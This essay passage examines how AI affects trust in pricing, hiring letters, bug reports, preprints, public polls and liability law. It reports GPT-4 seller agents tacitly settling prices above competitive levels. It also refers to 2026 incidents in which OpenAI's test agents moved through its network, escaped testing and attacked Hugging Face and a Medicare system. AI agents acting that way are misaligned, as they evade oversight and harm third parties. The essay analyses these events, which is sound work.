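Any owner could have switched the software off, so this was not clearly runaway automation. But each owner had a reason to leave it on, and if nobody agreed to raise prices, it is hard to assign blame. The result also complicates the claim that competition forces firms to automate. A station that adopted the software alone in a two-station market gained no extra margin, so its rival risked little by adopting later, unless the software saved money in other ways.

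Language models may make this kind of pricing easier, because a seller can instruct one in ordinary words. In 2024 Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for rival sellers in a simulated market. They asked each copy to maximise its own long-run profit and did not suggest colluding. Prices soon settled well above the competitive level, and harmless-looking changes to the instructions affected how far above. Some copies' written plans listed avoiding a price war as a goal. The experiment used a few sellers and a model that is now old, and no study like the German one covers language models in real shops.

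### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Employers on Freelancer.com, a site for hiring people to do short remote jobs, choose among applicants who each name a price and send a brief letter. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used the site's internal records to study 61,000 small coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which drew about 2.7 million applications.

A language model scored the applicants' letters from 0 to 18, mostly on whether the applicant had read and understood the particular job. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a letter scoring one standard deviation above average improved an applicant's chances of being hired as much as asking for 26 dollars less, on jobs with budgets of 30 to 250 dollars.

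Application letters were valuable to employers only because they took effort to write, and applicants who made the effort were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. After ChatGPT arrived, the website added a button in April 2023 that wrote the letter. In the table, all the figures after ChatGPT except the number of applications come from jobs posted from late March 2024.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
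|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Average letter score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as one more point for the letter | $9 | $3 |
| Price cut worth as much as a reputation score one standard deviation higher | $28 | $46 |

Cover letters got better on average, but employers gave them much less weight. Employers were right to do so, because among the people they hired, a better letter no longer predicted a better result. Among workers who used the site's own tool, those who spent longer on an application got lower scores, perhaps because the tool's unedited drafts scored so well.

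Galdin and Silbert then simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, but with letters that revealed nothing about ability. Employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19 per cent less often and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. Able workers tend to ask for more money, and without an informative letter to justify it they lose to cheaper applicants, as good cars lose to lemons in Akerlof's market. Average wages fell by 5 per cent. Employers gained very slightly, because the savings on wages more than offset the loss from hiring worse workers.

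The simulation is closer to a worst case than to what happened, since employers in 2024 still gave the letters some weight. The market also did not collapse. After ChatGPT's release, the share of posted jobs that led to a hire fell by only about 3 per cent, and the share completed by about 1 per cent.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) compares workers who gained access to an AI cover-letter tool with workers who did not. This gives better evidence of the tool's effect than comparing two periods, because other things also change between periods. Workers with access wrote better-tailored letters and got more replies from employers, and weak writers improved most. Each worker therefore had a good reason to use the tool, even though widespread use made everyone's letters less informative.

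*Labor market signals* (2026) found in field experiments that language models improved applicants' letters, especially the weaker ones, but did not win them more interviews, because the improvements came in standard passages that recruiters care little about. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people. This would help good writers if recruiters could tell which letters people had written themselves. On Freelancer.com, employers cannot see whether an applicant used the AI tool, and they have little time to guess. Galdin says in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* that employers receive around 60 applications within a few minutes.

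### Bug reports at curl

Volunteers maintain much of the software that the internet depends on, including curl, a program for transferring data. Like many projects, curl paid people who reported security flaws. During 2025 its maintainers received more and more AI-written reports of flaws that did not exist. False reports take time to rule out, particularly because their senders usually label them critical.

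curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, tried several remedies before giving up on payment, according to the Linux news site LWN. He made reporters declare whether they had used AI, and after three or four honest answers people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open a new account the next day. Public shaming worked a little. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

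The bad reports then almost disappeared. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), written in April, describes a project receiving about twice as many reports as in 2025, nearly all written with some help from AI and most very good. About 15 or 16 per cent described real vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI-written reports became common.

Curl's decision to stop paying for reports does not fully explain the change. Asked on social media what had changed, Stenberg, who posts as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". In an informal poll, more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend, which curl's decision could not have caused. Ending payment may still have discouraged some of the people who sent reports without checking them.

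Curl's maintainers lost trust in AI-written reports and then regained it, all within a few months, in one of the few measured cases of such a recovery. Slovic would expect lost trust to be much harder to regain, but the maintainers had to keep reading the reports, so they noticed when the reports improved.

Good reports were a burden too. By May the project was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, and each real flaw needed a fix and a public notice. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. In *What the bliss taught us* (2026), Stenberg reports that no emergency arose and the team came back rested, although he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited. In late October the maintainers began handling all but the most serious curl vulnerabilities in public, hoping that outsiders would share the work. Attackers can now read about those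 flaws for somewhat longer before a fix reaches users.

AI had helped curl's maintainers a great deal. In September a researcher at Anthropic used an AI scanner to find one of the worst flaws in curl for years, which in rare conditions could have let a hostile server run code on a user's machine. If the researcher had tried to report it in July, the report would have had to wait.

### The arXiv cap

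Scientists post papers on arXiv, the largest preprint server, before journals review them. Volunteer moderators check that submissions belong on the site but don't verify that they are correct. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month.

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month of the cap | 42,152 |

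The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of the cap, explains that people used to be able to write papers only so fast, so moderators had to restrain only the few who far exceeded that pace. The September submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

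The preprint server's author cap may have held some papers back, though one month is too little to be sure. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose by 4 per cent between September and October. But October is usually a busy month, and in 2024 the rise was almost a fifth.

As the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) points out, the cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so members of large collaborations can take turns submitting. A team of five can still post ten papers a month.

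These figures show that moderators are overloaded, but they don't measure whether scientists trust preprints less. Some of the extra papers are presumably good papers that AI helped people finish sooner. Other servers have had a clearer problem with quality. SocArXiv, a social science server, blamed AI-generated papers when it began requiring authors to link their submissions to a registered researcher identity. It then stopped accepting most new papers about AI for 90 days.

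### Who pays for the gates

In all three channels, people stopped trusting one type of message but kept dealing with its senders. Employers discounted letters but kept hiring freelancers, curl's developers kept fixing the flaws that strangers found, and scientists kept posting preprints. This loss of trust is much narrower than trust collapse, regardless of what these people think of AI in general.

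In these cases, automation spread while trust fell. The trust-collapse argument depends on this combination, which was hard to produce in the game-theory models. On Freelancer.com, the number of applications per job doubled even as employers stopped believing the letters. The sender decides whether to use AI, and the recipient has to deal with the result. An employer's distrust gives applicants no reason to go back to writing letters themselves, because those letters get no more credit.

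Recipients protected themselves by looking for something that AI could not easily produce, which mostly hurt honest people who did not have it. On Freelancer.com, they looked for a reputation. More than four-fifths of the workers who applied for jobs after ChatGPT's release had never been hired on the site, and a good cover letter had been one of their few ways to compete with workers who had. At curl, researchers who found real flaws lost their payment, as did people who reported invented ones.

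arXiv's cap is hardest on productive people who work alone, since they have no co-authors to submit for them. The biologist Avasthi (2026) objects that rejected papers count towards the limit, and that the pace of published science now depends on how much time volunteers have. She accepts that the load on them is a hard problem. Without the cap they would bear the cost themselves, and moderators who have had enough can leave.

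A fee can target bad submissions more precisely than a quota or a ban. Suppose a software project pays 500 dollars for each real flaw, and someone uses AI to produce reports that cost 1 dollar each and are right 1 time in 100. Each report earns 5 dollars on average, so it is worth sending thousands. A careful researcher who is right half the time earns an average of 250 dollars per report. Ending the reward would stop the AI user but also cost the researcher that 250 dollars. If the project instead charges a 10 dollar deposit, refunded when the flaw is real, the AI user loses money on average and the researcher still makes about 245 dollars per report.

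IJCAI, a large AI conference, tried something similar for 2026, charging $100 for each paper whose authors had also submitted others. A well-funded laboratory can pay this for 50 weak papers, but the fee may prevent a student in a poor country from submitting a second good one.

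## Surveys of public trust in AI

Americans have become more worried about AI since 2021, but surveys do not show that their trust in it has collapsed. Few trusted it to begin with, and their confidence has grown on one repeated question.

To detect a collapse in trust, pollsters have to ask the same question in the same words for years, because a change in wording can shift the answers as much as real events do. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) lists the lack of high-quality tracking studies as one of the main gaps in research on public attitudes to AI.

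### Questions repeated in the same words

Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) tracks how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel:

| | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
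| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Almost all of the shift in public concern about AI came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, while ChatGPT was spreading. Concern has barely changed in the three years since, although AI has become far more capable.

Gallup and Bentley University ask about trust directly, whereas Pew asks about feelings. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but above the levels of 2023 and 2024.

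Trust fell much further among adults under 30, from 30 to 20 per cent, and the share of them with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 per cent. One year's change in one age group is weaker evidence than a national trend because it rests on far fewer interviews. The share of young adults who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs also rose, from 62 per cent in 2025 to 75 per cent in 2026. Fear of unemployment may explain their distrust better than any lack of oversight does.

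Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked Americans in April 2025 and March 2026 how often they could trust information generated by AI. The share who answered "most of the time" or better was essentially unchanged, at 22 and then 21 per cent. Over the same period, the share who thought the people leading AI development did not represent their interests rose from 37 to 47 per cent. Only 5 per cent felt represented in each year, and the share who did not know enough to judge fell by 8 points, so it looks as if people without an opinion formed a negative one, rather than losing trust they once had.

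The biggest recent change, however, is a fall in distrust. *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, found that 49 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence that information from AI is reliable and factual, down from 64 per cent in 2024. Strong confidence rose from 5 to 9 per cent but is still rare. The share who put a good deal of trust in chatbots for information about the government rose from 3 to 7 per cent, while the share who put as much trust in federal agencies fell from 18 to 11 per cent.

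### Trust in what?

In the same AP-NORC poll, 52 per cent expected AI to hurt society more than help it over the next ten years, up from 44 per cent in a poll the previous September. Someone may find a chatbot accurate and still expect it to put people out of work.

News reports often conflate trust in AI with other attitudes towards it. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* covered Quinnipiac's March poll, but according to the article the trust figures were "virtually unchanged". Fortune (2026) cited a Verasight poll in which 56 per cent of Americans were anxious about AI's rise, and from which the pollsters drew conclusions about trustworthiness. Anxiety is a poor measure of trust, because a translator who trusts AI to translate well has more reason to be anxious than one who thinks it hopeless.

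AP-NORC seems to have mistaken figures on trust in AI for figures on its use. In a press release, AP-NORC (2026) reported that use of AI-powered search results had risen from 7 to 15 per cent, but the full results contain no question about how often people use them. The same two numbers appear under a question about how far people trust AI search to report election results accurately, although the 2024 version of that question was about chatbots.

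Americans have little trust in AI companies or in the government's ability to regulate AI. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University Poll published in September, found that 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), Ground News' summary of a Pew survey from February, reports that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and 59 per cent doubted that companies would develop it responsibly.

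Knowles and Richards would expect this, because they think the public distrusts AI when it doesn't see regulation working. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026) offers some further support. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83 per cent thought the government had done too little to regulate it, compared with 43 per cent of those who expected a very positive impact. But the pessimism could be the cause, since people who fear a technology usually want stricter rules for it.

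Company reputations fit the theory less well, because Knowles and Richards expect people to judge AI as a single institution. In a 2026 reputation ranking of 100 well-known brands, Axios and the pollster Harris placed Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th. Many people evidently tell AI companies apart, which should limit how far one company's failure damages the others. Some of their judgements may reflect politics more than safety. OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024, and 12 points higher in 2026.

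Pollsters can also read distrust into answers that have another explanation. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked in March who should read a medical scan if AI had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one per cent wanted both, 14 per cent wanted only a human and 3 per cent wanted only the AI. A Quinnipiac professor took this as a sign of distrust, but wanting both may be prudent, because a second reader can catch mistakes that a more accurate one misses.

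### Before and after the disclosures

OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach on 21 July 2026 and confirmed the wiki case on 5 September. The Medicare breach became public on 23 September. Most of the year's surveys were over by then. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) finished the second round of its survey two days before the Hugging Face announcement. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes one of the later polls, by AP-NORC, on the pace of AI.

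| Survey and subject | When people answered | Earlier use of the question |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, concern about AI | 22–28 June | Yearly since 2021 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, AI's impact on the country | 16 June–19 July | February–March 2026 |
| Gallup, trust in businesses' use of AI | Before publication in late July | Yearly since 2023 |
| AP-NORC, confidence in AI information | 29 July–10 August | August 2024 |
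| Quinnipiac University Poll, harm in daily life | Before publication on 30 September | March 2026 |
| AP-NORC poll in Fortune, pace of AI | Before publication on 8 October | None reported |

AP-NORC began its summer interviews eight days after the Hugging Face announcement and found that confidence in AI information was still well above its 2024 level. The announcement did not erase the two-year gain, but it may have reduced it. AP-NORC had not asked the question since 2024, so confidence could have been even higher in early July.

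Quinnipiac's question about harm comes closest to a proper comparison. In April 2025, 44 per cent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The share was 55 per cent in March 2026 and 53 per cent in the September poll. The increase came before anyone outside OpenAI knew what its agents had been doing, and it did not continue afterwards.

This is evidence against a large effect on public opinion, but it isn't decisive. The question was about harm rather than trust. Other things also happened during the six months, including calls by AI company leaders for a slowdown. Some people may have answered before they heard about the Medicare breach, which had been public for only a week when Quinnipiac published.

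When asked to choose, 52 per cent of people in the September poll were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent about AI agents doing harm on their own. Separately, 73 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. There is no earlier figure to compare this with, so it is unclear from this poll whether the disclosures made any difference.

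Comparisons between surveys of concern about AI can easily mislead. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the figure at 63 per cent in February, so concern seems unchanged when all respondents are counted. However, 16 per cent of Pew's respondents chose "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Excluding those respondents raises Pew's figure to 75 per cent, and one could then argue that concern had fallen by October. YouGov (2026), using a third wording, found 71 per cent in May.

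None of these organisations asked about trust both shortly before and shortly after 21 July. The market research company Morning Consult may have this data. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) describes how the company asks people every day, in more than 40 countries, whether they trust particular AI brands to do the right thing. That report stops at the end of April. The same figures for July to October would show whether trust in OpenAI dropped, whether it recovered, and whether trust in its competitors dropped too.

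### Outside the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI, so their opinions are a poor guide to everyone else's. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* (2026), a survey of 32 countries, they were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse. Canadians, Australians and Britons were also more nervous and less excited than most. Americans may be pessimistic partly because they have gained less from AI so far. Half of American workers said AI had saved them time, compared with an average of 62 per cent across all the countries.

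The best international evidence that trust has fallen comes from KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). Two-thirds of them used AI regularly, but only 46 per cent were willing to trust it. The researchers had also surveyed 17 of the countries in 2022, and people there now used AI more but trusted it less and worried about it more. The interviews ended in early 2025, so the incidents of 2026 did not cause this decline.

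In emerging economies, 57 per cent of people trusted AI, compared with 39 per cent in rich ones. Rich countries have on the whole done more to regulate AI, so differences in oversight are unlikely to be the main reason people in some countries trust it more than people in others. Oversight could still have an effect that other differences between the countries hide.

Australians were wary of OpenAI before they learned about the Medicare breach. The Australian Computer Society reports that the company had become the country's 19th most distrusted brand in a quarterly survey by the pollster Roy Morgan. It had risen seven places in the distrust ranking and entered the top 20 for the first time. In a separate survey by the privacy regulator, published in May, 4 per cent of Australians considered AI companies trustworthy. ChatGPT nevertheless has 10.5 million Australian users.

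A brand can also fall in a ranking because others improve, so the seven-place fall may exaggerate the change in trust. Roy Morgan's later surveys should still be informative, because few populations have had as much reason as Australians to reconsider their view of OpenAI.

### Why people use what they distrust

Use of AI is growing quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) has some of the most comparable figures, because NORC asked the same question three times during 2025. Between April and November, the share of Americans who never used AI in their personal lives fell from 51 to 38 per cent, and the share who used it daily rose from 14 to 21 per cent. Daily use at work rose from 15 to 23 per cent. People are also using AI more for serious matters such as health. According to Good Morning America, the health research organisation KFF found that 29 per cent of Americans consult AI about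 health at least monthly, up from 17 per cent in 2024.

This is the opposite of the withdrawal that a trust collapse would involve.

People can consistently use AI that they only partly trust, though a computer scientist at Quinnipiac called the contrast between use and trust a striking contradiction. Suppose a chatbot's draft saves an office worker 20 minutes when it is right, it is right half the time, and checking it takes 5 minutes. The worker gains 5 minutes per draft on average and would be correct to tell a pollster that AI is trustworthy "only some of the time", the most common answer in Quinnipiac's poll, at 49 per cent. That answer is also close to the selective trust that O'Neill recommends.

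People may also trust their own use of AI while distrusting the companies and governments around it. In AP-NORC's summer poll, 52 per cent of Americans expected AI to hurt society, while 26 per cent expected it to hurt them personally, the same share as in 2025. KFF found that 56 per cent of those who use AI for health information were confident they could tell what was true. In Annenberg's first survey, 34 per cent of heavy users expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, compared with 46 per cent of non-users. But optimists are probably more inclined to use AI in the first place, and even heavy users were more often negative than positive.

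Quinnipiac's figures seem to contradict this explanation, because most of its respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their own daily lives. The two polls probably differ because they offered different answers. Quinnipiac asked people to choose between more good and more harm. AP-NORC also let them answer that AI would make little difference to them or that they were not sure, and 56 per cent chose one of those two answers.

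Any confidence people have in their own use of AI may be misplaced. Only 20 per cent of Americans told AP-NORC that it was easy to verify whether AI-generated information was accurate, while 42 per cent said it was difficult. Some users are presumably in the same position as the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment.

Others may use AI because they have no choice, as Knowles and Richards argued. This is a weak explanation for chatbot use. Half of American adults did not use chatbots in February, and The Next Web (2026) reports that 60 per cent of those gave lack of interest as the reason, so people can evidently refuse. Refusing is harder for staff whose employer expects them to use AI, and harder still for people whose bank or welfare office uses it to make decisions about them. Surveys of chatbot use do not measure that kind of exposure.

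People may also exaggerate their distrust, because expressing it to a pollster has no consequences for them. Respondents who tell Roy Morgan that they distrust OpenAI can keep using ChatGPT. Dreksler and colleagues warn that people's opinions do not translate directly into actions.

Michele Levine, Roy Morgan's chief executive, told ACS that people will not stop using a distrusted brand overnight, but that it has "lower forgiveness and greater vulnerability" once a useful alternative appears. If she is right, distrust of OpenAI would lead customers to move to Anthropic or Google after a bad incident, while total use of AI kept rising. Subscription records could reveal this shift, which an opinion poll could easily miss.

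## Court cases and laws on who answers for automated decisions

Someone who distrusts an AI company can switch to a competitor, but a job applicant rejected by software needs a court or a regulator to hold anyone responsible. In the best-known cases, judges have readily found a company that could be held responsible. But the larger cases have taken years and have not yet established what the software did.

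### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from the common view that people deserve blame only for what they could foresee and control. This settles most disputes about an ordinary lift. The manufacturer is at fault if the cable was weak, and the owner is at fault if they overloaded the lift.

Matthias then imagines a lift that learns from experience how to serve its passengers and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift worked out the rule it was following after it was installed, so the manufacturer did not write the rule and the owner could not have known about it. Neither could foresee or prevent the delay, so neither deserves blame, and blaming the lift would be pointless. Matthias concludes that people must either give up machines that learn or accept that nobody is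 responsible for some of the harm those machines do.

The step about foresight is the weakest. The manufacturer could not have predicted that particular delay, but it could have predicted that a lift that learns would sometimes behave badly, and it could have limited waits to five minutes. OpenAI's staff did not foresee the attack on Hugging Face, but they knew two weeks earlier that agents were moving through the company's network.

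In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), the philosopher Daniel Tigard argues that holding people responsible can mean asking them to explain what happened or make amends, as well as blaming them. A developer who could not have prevented a failure can still do both. The law already requires some people to make amends for harm that was not their fault. For example, an employer generally has to pay for harm that an employee negligently causes at work, even if the employer chose and trained the employee with care. A legislature could likewise require whoever deploys an AI system to pay for the harm it causes.

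Such a rule would compensate victims without identifying anyone to blame. The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that people want to punish someone for serious harm, and may look for a scapegoat if nobody deserves punishment. But accountability in Bovens's sense is possible even when nobody is to blame.

*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that three things now combine to leave nobody answerable for what an AI agent does: many parties contribute to its actions, it acts faster than people can intervene, and lawmakers wrote the existing rules for human decisions. The paper also warns that calling a system "autonomous" hides the people who set its goals and permissions. That warning weakens the paper's main claim, because a court can question those people even when several companies share the fault.

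### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that blame often falls on a person who had little control over the automated system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she studied accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In Elish's cases, the human operators absorbed the blame, which protected the technology's reputation.

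On Flight 447, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious errors but had to take over at a very difficult moment.

Elish chose accidents that illustrate the pattern, so her examples do not show how common it is. The Horizon scandal fits it almost perfectly, because courts convicted users of the software over shortfalls that the software had created. Robodebt and the OpenAI incidents fit it badly, since most of the criticism fell on ministers, senior officials and the company. An operator is probably most exposed to blame when working alone with a machine whose records belong to someone else.

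### A chatbot's promise

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims online.

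In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected this argument. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including 651 in damages.

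The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but its reasoning here is ordinary. A company that carelessly gives a customer false information has to compensate the customer for the loss, and nobody needs to work out who controlled the chatbot's wording. The case was also unusually easy to bring. Moffatt knew a chatbot had given the answer, had a screenshot of it, could compare it with the written policy, and did not need a lawyer.

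### Hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, had much less information to work with. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), he claims to have applied for 80 to 100 positions from 2018 on. In June 2021 he complained to the federal employment regulator, which dismissed the complaint 17 months later. In February 2023 he sued Workday, whose software the employers had used, rather than the employers.

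Mobley relies on a rule against disparate impact, which bars practices that put a protected group at a disadvantage without good reason, even if nobody intended it. If software recommended 30 per cent of applicants under 40 but only 15 per cent of equally qualified older ones, the company responsible would have to justify the difference. The rule does not depend on what anyone foresaw, so Matthias's responsibility gap does not arise.

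It was less clear that Workday could be sued under discrimination law, which mainly covers employers. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) explains that Mobley treats Workday as the employers' "agent". Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on this theory in July 2024 because employers had allegedly delegated part of the job of rejecting applicants to Workday. If her view prevails, a software company cannot avoid discrimination law just because its customers do the hiring.

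In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to join Mobley's age discrimination claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) reports that Mobley had to meet only a "low bar" for this step. More than 15,000 people have joined. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age discrimination law.

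On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the group and to reject wider claims that would cover race, sex and disability as well as age. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that it made none of the decisions, that each employer switches on and configures the features, and that no evidence shows the software ever scored most of the 15,000. It also points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from the nearly 500 that had not.

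That comparison would be strong evidence if it covered how often applicants succeeded, but most job applicants are rejected or hear nothing wherever they apply. If fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, however, many people in the group may have no claim against Workday. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, almost six years after Mobley first complained, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

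### Care denials

UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, is defending a lawsuit that customers and the estates of customers who had died filed against it and its subsidiary naviHealth in November 2023. The plaintiffs allege that a program called nH Predict replaced doctors in deciding when to stop paying for care. The program estimates how much care patients will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar earlier patients.

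Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, describes the case of Gene Lokken, the patient the lawsuit is named after, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites internal documents that set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1 per cent of the program's estimate. If that applied to each patient, staff would have had a margin of less than five hours on a 20-day stay.

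UnitedHealth says its medical directors make coverage decisions, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025). A judge dismissed most of the case in February 2025 because federal law on Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, overrides state law on the same subject. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let two of the seven claims proceed, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the duty to deal in good faith. UnitedHealth's contracts promised that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" would decide what care it covered.

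The judge also excused the plaintiffs from finishing a four-stage appeal before they sued. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that neared the end of the process. If so, no patient could have got a final decision to challenge in court.

Under the contract claim, the plaintiffs do not have to prove that nH Predict was inaccurate, only that it decided in place of the staff named in the contract. The claim offers weak protection to future patients, because an insurer could drop the promise that staff will decide from its next contract. The court may also have to decide whether a doctor who approves the program's estimate without properly checking it has made a decision.

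The court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and how its internal AI review board oversaw it. UnitedHealth can withhold the program's data, rules and source code. The order cites a Senate investigation that found the company's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. This increase is consistent with the plaintiffs' account, although UnitedHealth might have been approving too much before then.

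In September 2026 the court let UnitedHealth add a new defence (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The plaintiffs want compensation for overpaying for their insurance, because they say they did not get the doctors' review they had paid for (*Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth replies with the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts do not revise prices that a regulator has accepted. The court had scheduled the case to be ready for trial in December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), but the new defence has already delayed one deadline and is likely to delay others.

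### Duties in Europe and California

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the most detailed attempt to assign duties before anything goes wrong. In "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, developers must design systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. The operators in the accidents Elish describes could have benefited from that support, but making a specific person responsible for overseeing each system could also make it easier to blame that person.

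These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed most of them that year.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| EU: human oversight of high-risk AI, and reports of serious incidents involving it | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts |
| EU: reports of serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
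| California: reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |

The EU also abandoned a proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue. Under the 2022 proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases would have presumed that a company's breach of its duties caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Medsker and Virmani describe the delays and the withdrawal as a retreat.

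But another directive partly serves the same purpose. EU countries must apply new product liability rules to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The rules cover software, let courts order companies to disclose evidence, and allow a court to presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. They apply to death, injury, and damage to property or data, so they would help a patient injured by faulty software but not a rejected job applicant.

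California's SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful models. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Each violation can cost such a company up to $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue.

Neither law fits the agent incidents of 2026 well. SB 53 mostly requires a report when someone has died or been injured, or when a catastrophe has begun. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach probably would not have required a report. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model's release, except for tests in real-world conditions. Lawyers could dispute whether a test falls under that exception once the agents escape from it.

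### Legal action over the agent incidents

On 3 August 2026, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Alabama and 14 other states asked the company to keep its records and stop the kind of tests that had led to the attack, according to Novaknown's *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena* (2026). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued a subpoena for documents on 24 August. His office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) accuses the company of a "complete lack of oversight". That is an exaggeration, because OpenAI's staff did assess the June alert, although they misjudged it.

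Marshall is investigating under Alabama's law against deceptive trade practices and other consumer-protection laws. These laws fit the case poorly because the victim was another company and OpenAI was not selling the models that attacked it. The state would have a stronger case if it could show that OpenAI misled customers about how carefully it tests its products.

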